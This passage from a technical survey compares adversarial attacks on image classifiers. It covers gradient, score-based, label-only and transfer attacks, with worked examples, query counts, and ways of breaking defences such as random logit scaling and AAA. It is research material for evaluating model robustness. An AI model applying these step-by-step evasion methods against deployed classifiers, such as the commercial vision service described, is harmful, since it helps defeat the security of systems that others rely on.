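At 4/255 the random-target test barely distinguishes the three networks. The attack succeeds 0.4% or 0.5% of the time on each, although their accuracies under untargeted attack differ by up to eight points. At 16/255 the untargeted accuracies are all close to zero, and the targeted test separates the networks better. Qin and colleagues doubt that robustness at 16/255 is a sensible goal, because their attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes.

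The choice of goal doesn't explain every defence that failed on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They cited the argument about dog breeds and used targeted attacks for both training and testing. They reported 27.9% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Engstrom and colleagues measured 0.6% accuracy under a targeted attack, which reached its target on 98.6% of images, and 0.1% under an untargeted attack. They found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly, and they ran their own attack for up to 1,000 steps. The 27.9% and the 0.6% aren't directly comparable, because Engstrom and colleagues had to use the released models, which were not the ones behind the published figure.

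They object to how Kannan and colleagues used Athalye and colleagues' recommendation of random targets for judging attacks. Training with random targets changes what the network learns to resist, and testing with them alone is too weak to show that a defence is secure. The objection seems right. Random targets are a fair way to compare two attacks on ImageNet, but a claim about a network's robust accuracy needs an untargeted attack, preferably one that also tries several classes separately.

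### Carrying a chosen label over to another network

In 2016, the Carlini and Wagner attacks reached a random target class on every ImageNet image, using white-box access. Reaching the target is much harder when the attacker computes the image on one network and uses it on another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred of these transfer attacks under common settings. For most attacks, they computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet images, then tested the results on seven other undefended networks and five defences.

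The table gives success rates for four attacks, each run both with a target class and with any error accepted. All four alter the image, for instance by shuffling its blocks or warping it, before computing a gradient. The published averages cover all 13 models, including the ResNet-50 itself, so the table also gives the average for the seven other undefended networks.

| Attack | Any error, seven networks | Chosen class, seven networks | Any error, all 13 | Chosen class, all 13 |
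|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% | 74.0% | 23.6% |
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% | 73.0% | 17.6% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% | 74.4% | 23.8% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 56.6% |

The attacks had 300 steps to reach a chosen class and only 10 to cause any error, so the gap would probably be wider with equal computation. L2T, which learns which alterations to combine, is the exception and loses little on undefended networks. It also beat all four attacks designed for targets in the same comparison, and three of those four did worse than BSR and DeCoWA as well. Wang and colleagues' own results therefore don't support their statement that attacks designed for targets generally do better than adapted untargeted ones.

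Targeted attacks almost never transfer to defended networks. On an adversarially trained network, the four attacks in the table reached the chosen class on at most 0.2% of images. The network misclassified 45% to 51% of the images from these attacks, but it also misclassified about 40% under even the weakest attacks, so it would probably make many of those errors without any attack. A fifth attack, OPS, reportedly reached its target on 45.2% of images on this network, but only 19.7% on an undefended VGG-16. No other attack in the comparison shows this pattern, and the figures need checking.

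Papers that introduce new targeted attacks report large gains from low starting points. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks many regions of the image at once. With VGG-16 as the source network and a plain cross-entropy loss, it raised average success on random targets from 0.2% to 10.2%. With a stronger loss and a better source network, success rose from 38.6% to 49.7%. Attacks computed on older convolutional networks succeed less often against vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), five attacks computed on a ResNet-50 had average success rates of 3.1% to 12.8% on four transformer-based networks, and fine-tuning the finished images raised these to 6.9% to 16.2%.

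*AIM* (2025) reports 24.39% on one transformer, compared with 5.90% for the best earlier method, TTP. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods from a ResNet-50, AIM reached 12.2% on their transformer and TTP reached 8.0%, so AIM's advantage may depend a good deal on the networks and target classes.

The choice of target class can affect an attack's success as much as the method. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes its perturbations on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and tests them on seven CIFAR-100 networks. Average success was 93.6% with "bicycle" as the target and 40.5% with "road". The paper attributes this gap to networks recognising some classes by colour or broad shading, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. Success also depended on the network, with "road" working on 14.6% of images on a ResNet and 93.1% on a vision transformer.

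## What the attacker has to know about the model

All five founding attacks compute gradients with respect to the pixels, but they differ in which gradients they compute and how many times. The table gives the values at the grey four-pixel image, with B as the target class for the attacks that need one.

| Attack | What it differentiates | Result on the four-pixel image | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
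| FGSM | Loss for the correct class | (1.07, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27) | Once |
| L-BFGS | Loss for the target class | (−2.93, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27) | Every iteration, for each value of c |
| DeepFool | Margin of each rival class | (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) | Every step |
| JSMA | Every logit | (−1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5), (2.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Before every change |
| Carlini and Wagner | Margin between the target and the highest other logit | (4, 0, 0, 0) | Every iteration, for each value of c |

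On an MNIST digit, FGSM reads 784 derivatives in total, while JSMA reads the whole Jacobian, 7,840 derivatives, before every change.

All of these values come from backpropagation, which multiplies by each layer's weights in turn, so the attacker needs the architecture and the parameters. In the four-pixel classifier, the margin gradients are differences between weights. None of the five attacks uses the training data, although NIST's definition of white-box access includes it.

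### Why a loss made of logits still needs the weights

Carlini and Wagner's attack assumes white-box access, for which *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons: the loss is a difference between logits, which are internal to the network, and minimising it requires backpropagation.

If a model returns all its probabilities, the only real obstacle for an attacker is the need for backpropagation. An attacker who reads 0.665 for A and 0.200 for B can compute B's logit margin over A as log 0.200 − log 0.665 = −1.2. The attacker then knows the size of the gap, but not that pixel 1 is the only pixel that can close it. A white-box attacker can see this from the gradient, (4, 0, 0, 0).

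### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using only its values. The attack keeps Carlini and Wagner's objective but computes the margin from log-probabilities and estimates the gradient by finite differences. For each pixel value i, it queries the model twice, with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered:

ĝ_i = (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

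Here e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. On the four-pixel image, raising pixel 1 by h changes B's margin over A to −1.1996, and lowering it by h changes the margin to −1.2004. Dividing the difference, 0.0008, by 2h, or 0.0002, gives the correct derivative, 4.

A full estimate takes two queries per value, which means 8 for the four-pixel image, 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 536,406 for a 299 × 299 colour image. An attack may need hundreds of gradients, so Chen and colleagues reduce the cost as follows:

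- The attack picks 128 values at random, estimates only their derivatives and updates those values immediately.
- On ImageNet, it optimises a 32 × 32 colour perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image. This cuts the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072.
- For difficult images, it later switches to perturbations of 64 × 64 and 128 × 128.
- At these larger sizes, it samples more often from regions where earlier steps made large changes.

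On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the untargeted version always succeeded, with average L2 distances of 1.50 and 0.20, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for the white-box attack on the same networks. However, it could require many queries. The MNIST attack could run for 3,000 iterations with 128 derivatives each, or 768,000 queries at two per derivative, and it could repeat this for up to nine values of c.

Chen and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 model trained on ImageNet, using at most 384,000 queries per image, fewer than a single full gradient estimate would take. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, but its average distance was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. They also tried a deliberately hard targeted attack, making the model classify an image of a bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the gradual increase in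 perturbation size.

### Random directions and random squares

Testing pixels one at a time wastes queries because most pixels barely affect the loss. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) instead test random directions, using natural evolution strategies (NES). NES draws a vector u of Gaussian noise, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, and multiplies u by the slope between the two results. It averages these products over several vectors to estimate the gradient, and the attack takes a PGD step along the estimate's sign.

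For example, the gradient of the four-pixel classifier can be estimated from two directions whose entries are all 1 or −1. Along (1, −1, 1, 1), B's margin over A rises at a rate of 4, and multiplying the direction by this rate gives the estimate (4, −4, 4, 4). Along (1, 1, −1, −1), the rate is also 4, so the estimate is (4, 4, −4, −4). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (4, 0, 0, 0), found with four queries instead of eight. With random directions, the errors rarely cancel exactly, so real estimates are noisy. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate on images with 268,203 values, and their estimates were accurate enough to guide the attack.

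Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, don't estimate a gradient at all. Their attack uses random search, which tries a change and keeps it only if the loss improves. In the L∞ version, nearly every pixel value stays at +ε or −ε from the original throughout, because successful L∞ perturbations usually look like this. The attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe set at random to +ε or −ε.
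2. Choose a square at a random position and pick +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel inside it.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over the highest other class has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, and stop when the label is wrong.

Changing a block of pixels together can succeed where changing single pixels fails. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the stripes on the four-pixel image are (+, −, +, −). B is 0.2 behind A, and C is 1.6 behind. Changing any one pixel leaves the closest rival at least 0.2 behind, so the search would reject the change. Raising pixels 2 to 4 together puts C ahead by 0.4. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small square patches.

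The L2 limit applies to all the pixels together, so the L2 version resets the perturbation in one window to zero so that it can strengthen the perturbation in another without exceeding the limit.

### Query counts on the same models

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran several untargeted score-based attacks on the same undefended networks, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Bandits estimates gradients, reusing information from the previous step and neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each derivative. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

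| Network | NES | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 99.5% (347) | 100% (213) | 100% (213) | 100% (115) |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 99.0% (548) | 100% (338) | 100% (274) | 100% (261) |
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 100% (395) | 100% (210) | 100% (282) | 100% (119) |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 99.3% (1,406) | 99.6% (428) | 100% (314) | 100% (74) |

Without a defence, hiding the parameters therefore offers almost no protection at this budget. Square Attack needs fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet images are much larger. This may be partly because a fixed L∞ budget allows a perturbation with a larger L2 norm when an image has more values. NES, which has to estimate a direction across every dimension of the image, needs more queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

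### When the model returns only a label

In decision-based attacks, the model's reply is informative only near a decision boundary, so the attacks start from an image the model already misclassifies and move towards the original.

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which does this by trial and error. It combines a random step along the boundary with a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong, adjusting the step size as it goes. On the four-pixel classifier it could start from (1, 0, 0, 0), which has the label B and lies 1.0 from the grey image. It would accept a move to (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2), which keeps the label B and cuts the distance to 0.71, but reject a move to (0.75, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which gives the label A. Brendel and colleagues report final perturbations about as small as those of gradient-based attacks on standard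 image tasks.

HopSkipJump gets more from each label by estimating which way the boundary faces:

1. Move the misclassified image towards the original by repeated halving, until it lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add small random vectors to it and query the label each time. Average the vectors, reversing those that bring back the correct label.
3. Take a step in the averaged direction, deeper into the wrong class, and return to step 1.

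From (1, 0, 0, 0), the halving search reaches the boundary at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which is 0.6 from the grey image. Random vectors that raise pixel 1 give B and those that lower it give A, so the average points roughly along (1, 0, 0, 0). A step of 0.2 in that direction leads to (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the next halving search reaches (0.8, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32), which is 0.43 from the grey image. Another round reduces the distance to 0.35, and the minimum is 0.30.

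Ilyas and colleagues used a single Inception v3 to measure how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker can't see the model's scores. Each attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen target class within an L∞ budget of 0.05.

| What the model returns | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
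| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When only the top class is visible, the attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually makes it more like the original, keeping the target as the top class. In the label-only case, the attack gets no probability, so it adds random noise to the image 50 times and counts how often the model still returns the target label. Each score query therefore becomes 50 label queries, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold increase in the last row. The label-only result comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000.

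Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for one commercial image classifier. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 if the attacker sees all the probabilities and $6,500 if the attacker sees only labels. They also used the method for partial scores to make Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, partly because they use information from other models. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a public network to compute gradients for 9,000 ImageNet images, separate from the images it attacks, and trains an autoencoder to compress these gradients. The attack then draws its random vectors from the compressed space instead of from all possible pixel changes. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted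 attacks on 100 images per network, and the brackets show the accuracy that remains at an L2 budget of 2. Sign-Opt and RamBoAttack are two other label-only attacks.

| Network | Sign-Opt | RamBoAttack | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, compressed space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 5.57 (75%) | 1.88 (46%) | 1.63 (39%) | 1.07 (20%) |
| EfficientNet (ImageNet) | 5.32 (86%) | 2.05 (54%) | 2.05 (51%) | 1.40 (31%) |
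| ResNet-50 (bird species) | 3.05 (67%) | 2.53 (60%) | 2.64 (66%) | 0.82 (20%) |
| ResNet-34 (car models) | 3.09 (67%) | 2.73 (66%) | 2.94 (73%) | 2.51 (59%) |

On the bird network, ordinary HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66%, while the compressed version needed fewer than 1,000. The gain on the car network was much smaller. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbations occupy few dimensions, because every gradient of the loss is a combination of the class gradients. That is true at any one point, but the class gradients differ from image to image, so only the experiments support the claim that a single compressed space will suit every image.

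More information about the model doesn't guarantee a smaller perturbation. In the same study, the score-based Bandits attack had a median L2 distance of 10.55 on ImageNet, several times that of HopSkipJump. Bandits is designed to succeed within a fixed budget, while HopSkipJump keeps shrinking a perturbation that already works.

### Attacks computed on another model

An attacker who can't query the target can train or download a different network for the same task, called a surrogate, and run a white-box attack on it. The attack works if the target makes the same mistake on the resulting input. The 2013 experiments on MNIST networks showed that this can happen. The method requires no queries, but the attacker needs suitable data and can't check the result before using it. Making the target output a chosen class this way is much harder than causing an error.

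Papernot and colleagues found a way to make the surrogate resemble the target more closely. In Bhambri and colleagues' timeline of black-box attacks, this method is the earliest entry, from February 2016. The attacker trains the surrogate, which they call a substitute, on the target's own answers:

1. Collect a small set of images and ask the target for their labels.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
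3. Use the substitute's Jacobian to alter each image in the direction that most affects its label.
4. Ask the target to label the altered images, add them to the set and train again.
5. After several rounds, run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the results to the target.

The method needs only labels, and the attacker can reuse one substitute for any number of images. Chen and colleagues tested it with 150 starting images and five rounds. If each round doubles the set, this takes at most 4,800 labels in total, a tiny number compared with ZOO's budget for a single digit. The success rates were much lower too:

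| Attack | MNIST, any error | MNIST, chosen class | CIFAR-10, any error | CIFAR-10, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Substitute with FGSM | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Substitute with Carlini and Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The substitute had an advantage because it shared the target's architecture, which an attacker wouldn't normally know. FGSM also had a very large budget of ε = 0.4. However, 150 images may be too few to copy a CIFAR-10 network well, and the comparison doesn't show how the substitute would do with as many queries as ZOO used.

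A more recent test shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (El Khayati, Semma and colleagues, 2026) tested four small networks against Square Attack and against FGSM and PGD images computed on a surrogate. On one dataset, Square Attack cut a MobileNet's accuracy from 98.1% to 23.9%, while the transferred PGD images cut it only to 85.2%, but plain Gaussian noise cut it to 28.2%. On the other dataset, noise and Square Attack both left the same architecture at 3.54%, about chance for the 28 Arabic letters. The paper doesn't report the size of the perturbations, but they were probably so large that almost any disturbance would have worked. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much queries help an attacker.

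### Model, data, training and defence

"White-box" and "black-box" describe access to the model, but a surrogate also requires data and a training method. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, therefore divide an attacker's knowledge into four categories:

| Category | What the attacker may have |
|---|---|
| Model | Parameters, exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, scores for chosen inputs, or labels for chosen inputs |
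| Data | The training data, other data from the same distribution, or unrelated data |
| Training | The whole training procedure, or single facts about it such as the loss |
| Defence | The defence and its settings, the defence without its settings, or a list of possible defences |

Within each category, one kind of information ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Parameters rank above scores, and scores rank above labels. Parameters also rank above the architecture, but scores and the architecture have no order between them because an attacker can't derive either from the other. This gives a precise reason why the levels in Papernot's grid are only loosely ordered.

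The ranking compares single answers, but an attacker can combine the answers to many queries. In the four-pixel classifier, each margin has four weights and one constant, so five well-chosen score queries are enough to work out both margins completely. The attacker can then carry out any margin-based attack as if the weights were public.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, mostly from 2022 onwards, and selected 20 for closer study. These are average success rates for untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks, as the papers themselves report them:

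| What the attacker has | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Possible architectures, training data and training procedure (transfer) | 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5% |
| Labels | 99.5% |
| Scores | 98.5% |
| Parameters | 97.1% and 100% |

They conclude that extra data and training knowledge can make up for most of what a transfer attacker lacks. The evidence is suggestive at best, as they largely acknowledge, because the attacks used different norms, budgets and networks. Labels appear slightly more useful than scores in the table, but the information itself can't be the cause, since anyone with scores also has the labels.

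The success rates also count images that the network gets wrong without any attack. These made up about 25% of images for the transfer attack with the 93.5% success rate. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose subtracting the square of this ordinary error rate from the square of the success rate, which gives the attack a score of 0.81 out of 1. None of the papers they collected used knowledge of a defence, so their survey can't measure how much that category of knowledge helps an attacker.

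### A defence that scrambles the scores

If an attack depends on small differences between scores, a defender can try to corrupt the scores without changing the labels. Dashtbani and colleagues do this by multiplying all the logits by a new random positive factor at every query. This never changes which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same.

On the grey four-pixel image, A's probability is 0.665 without the defence, 0.50 with m = 0.5 and 0.99999 with m = 10. Suppose ZOO estimates the derivative with respect to pixel 1, and the defence happens to use m = 1 for the brighter image and m = 2 for the darker one. The margins are then −1.1996 and −2.4008, so ZOO's estimate is about 6,000 instead of 4.

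The table gives success rates at a limit of 10,000 queries, with m drawn from the ranges shown.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, no defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 | ImageNet ResNet-50, no defence | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 100% | 21.4% |
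| Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 100% | 48.5% |

Square Attack still fools the defended ImageNet network on almost half the images, and its successful attacks take only 14 queries on average. Many of these successes probably come from the initial stripes or the first few squares, which use little information from the model's scores.

An attacker who knows about the defence can repeat each query and average the results. With ten queries per step, Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 40.5% to 55.5% for the narrow range of m and from 36.3% to 42.5% for the wide one. A defence that adds noise to the input did worse under the same averaging, and attacks succeeded on up to 82.7% of images.

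Averaging may not be the attacker's best response, though. AutoAttack's DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so the random factor cancels. The defended model in these experiments returns its scaled logits, so an attacker could compute DLR from a single query and use it to guide the search. This should remove most of the protection on any task with at least three classes.

Dashtbani and colleagues point out that the defence does nothing against label-only attacks, because it doesn't change the labels. For the same reason, it can't stop adversarial images computed on a surrogate. It also makes the probabilities less reliable for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

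An earlier defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) changes the logits by a fixed rule, so that the loss the attacker sees rises and falls in waves and the search gets stuck. Dashtbani and colleagues broke it by making Square Attack reverse direction after ten failed attempts in a row. This raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

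### How attacks without gradients expose gradient masking

If a score-based, label-only or transfer attack beats a gradient attack on the same network at the same budget, the gradient attack must be failing to find some adversarial examples. The usual explanation is gradient masking, as it was for the ImageNet network trained on one-step adversarial examples.

Some black-box attacks can't reveal gradient masking. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel of the four-pixel image to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The gradient at 0.5 is now zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged. ZOO fails too, because 0.5001 and 0.4999 both round to 0.5. NES fails for the same reason if its noise is small. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that gradient masking affects attacks based on finite differences for this reason. Square Attack still works because it makes full-size changes and compares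 the results. Raising all four pixels by 0.3 puts C ahead of A by 0.8 despite the rounding. Label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack also work, since they rely only on where the label changes.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch such cases. A failed attack without gradients is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may have run out of queries. Random logit scaling creates the opposite problem, since it misleads Square Attack but leaves the network's gradients intact. A white-box attacker can ignore the random factor and differentiate the original logits, so testing this defence with Square Attack alone would make the network look far more robust than it is.
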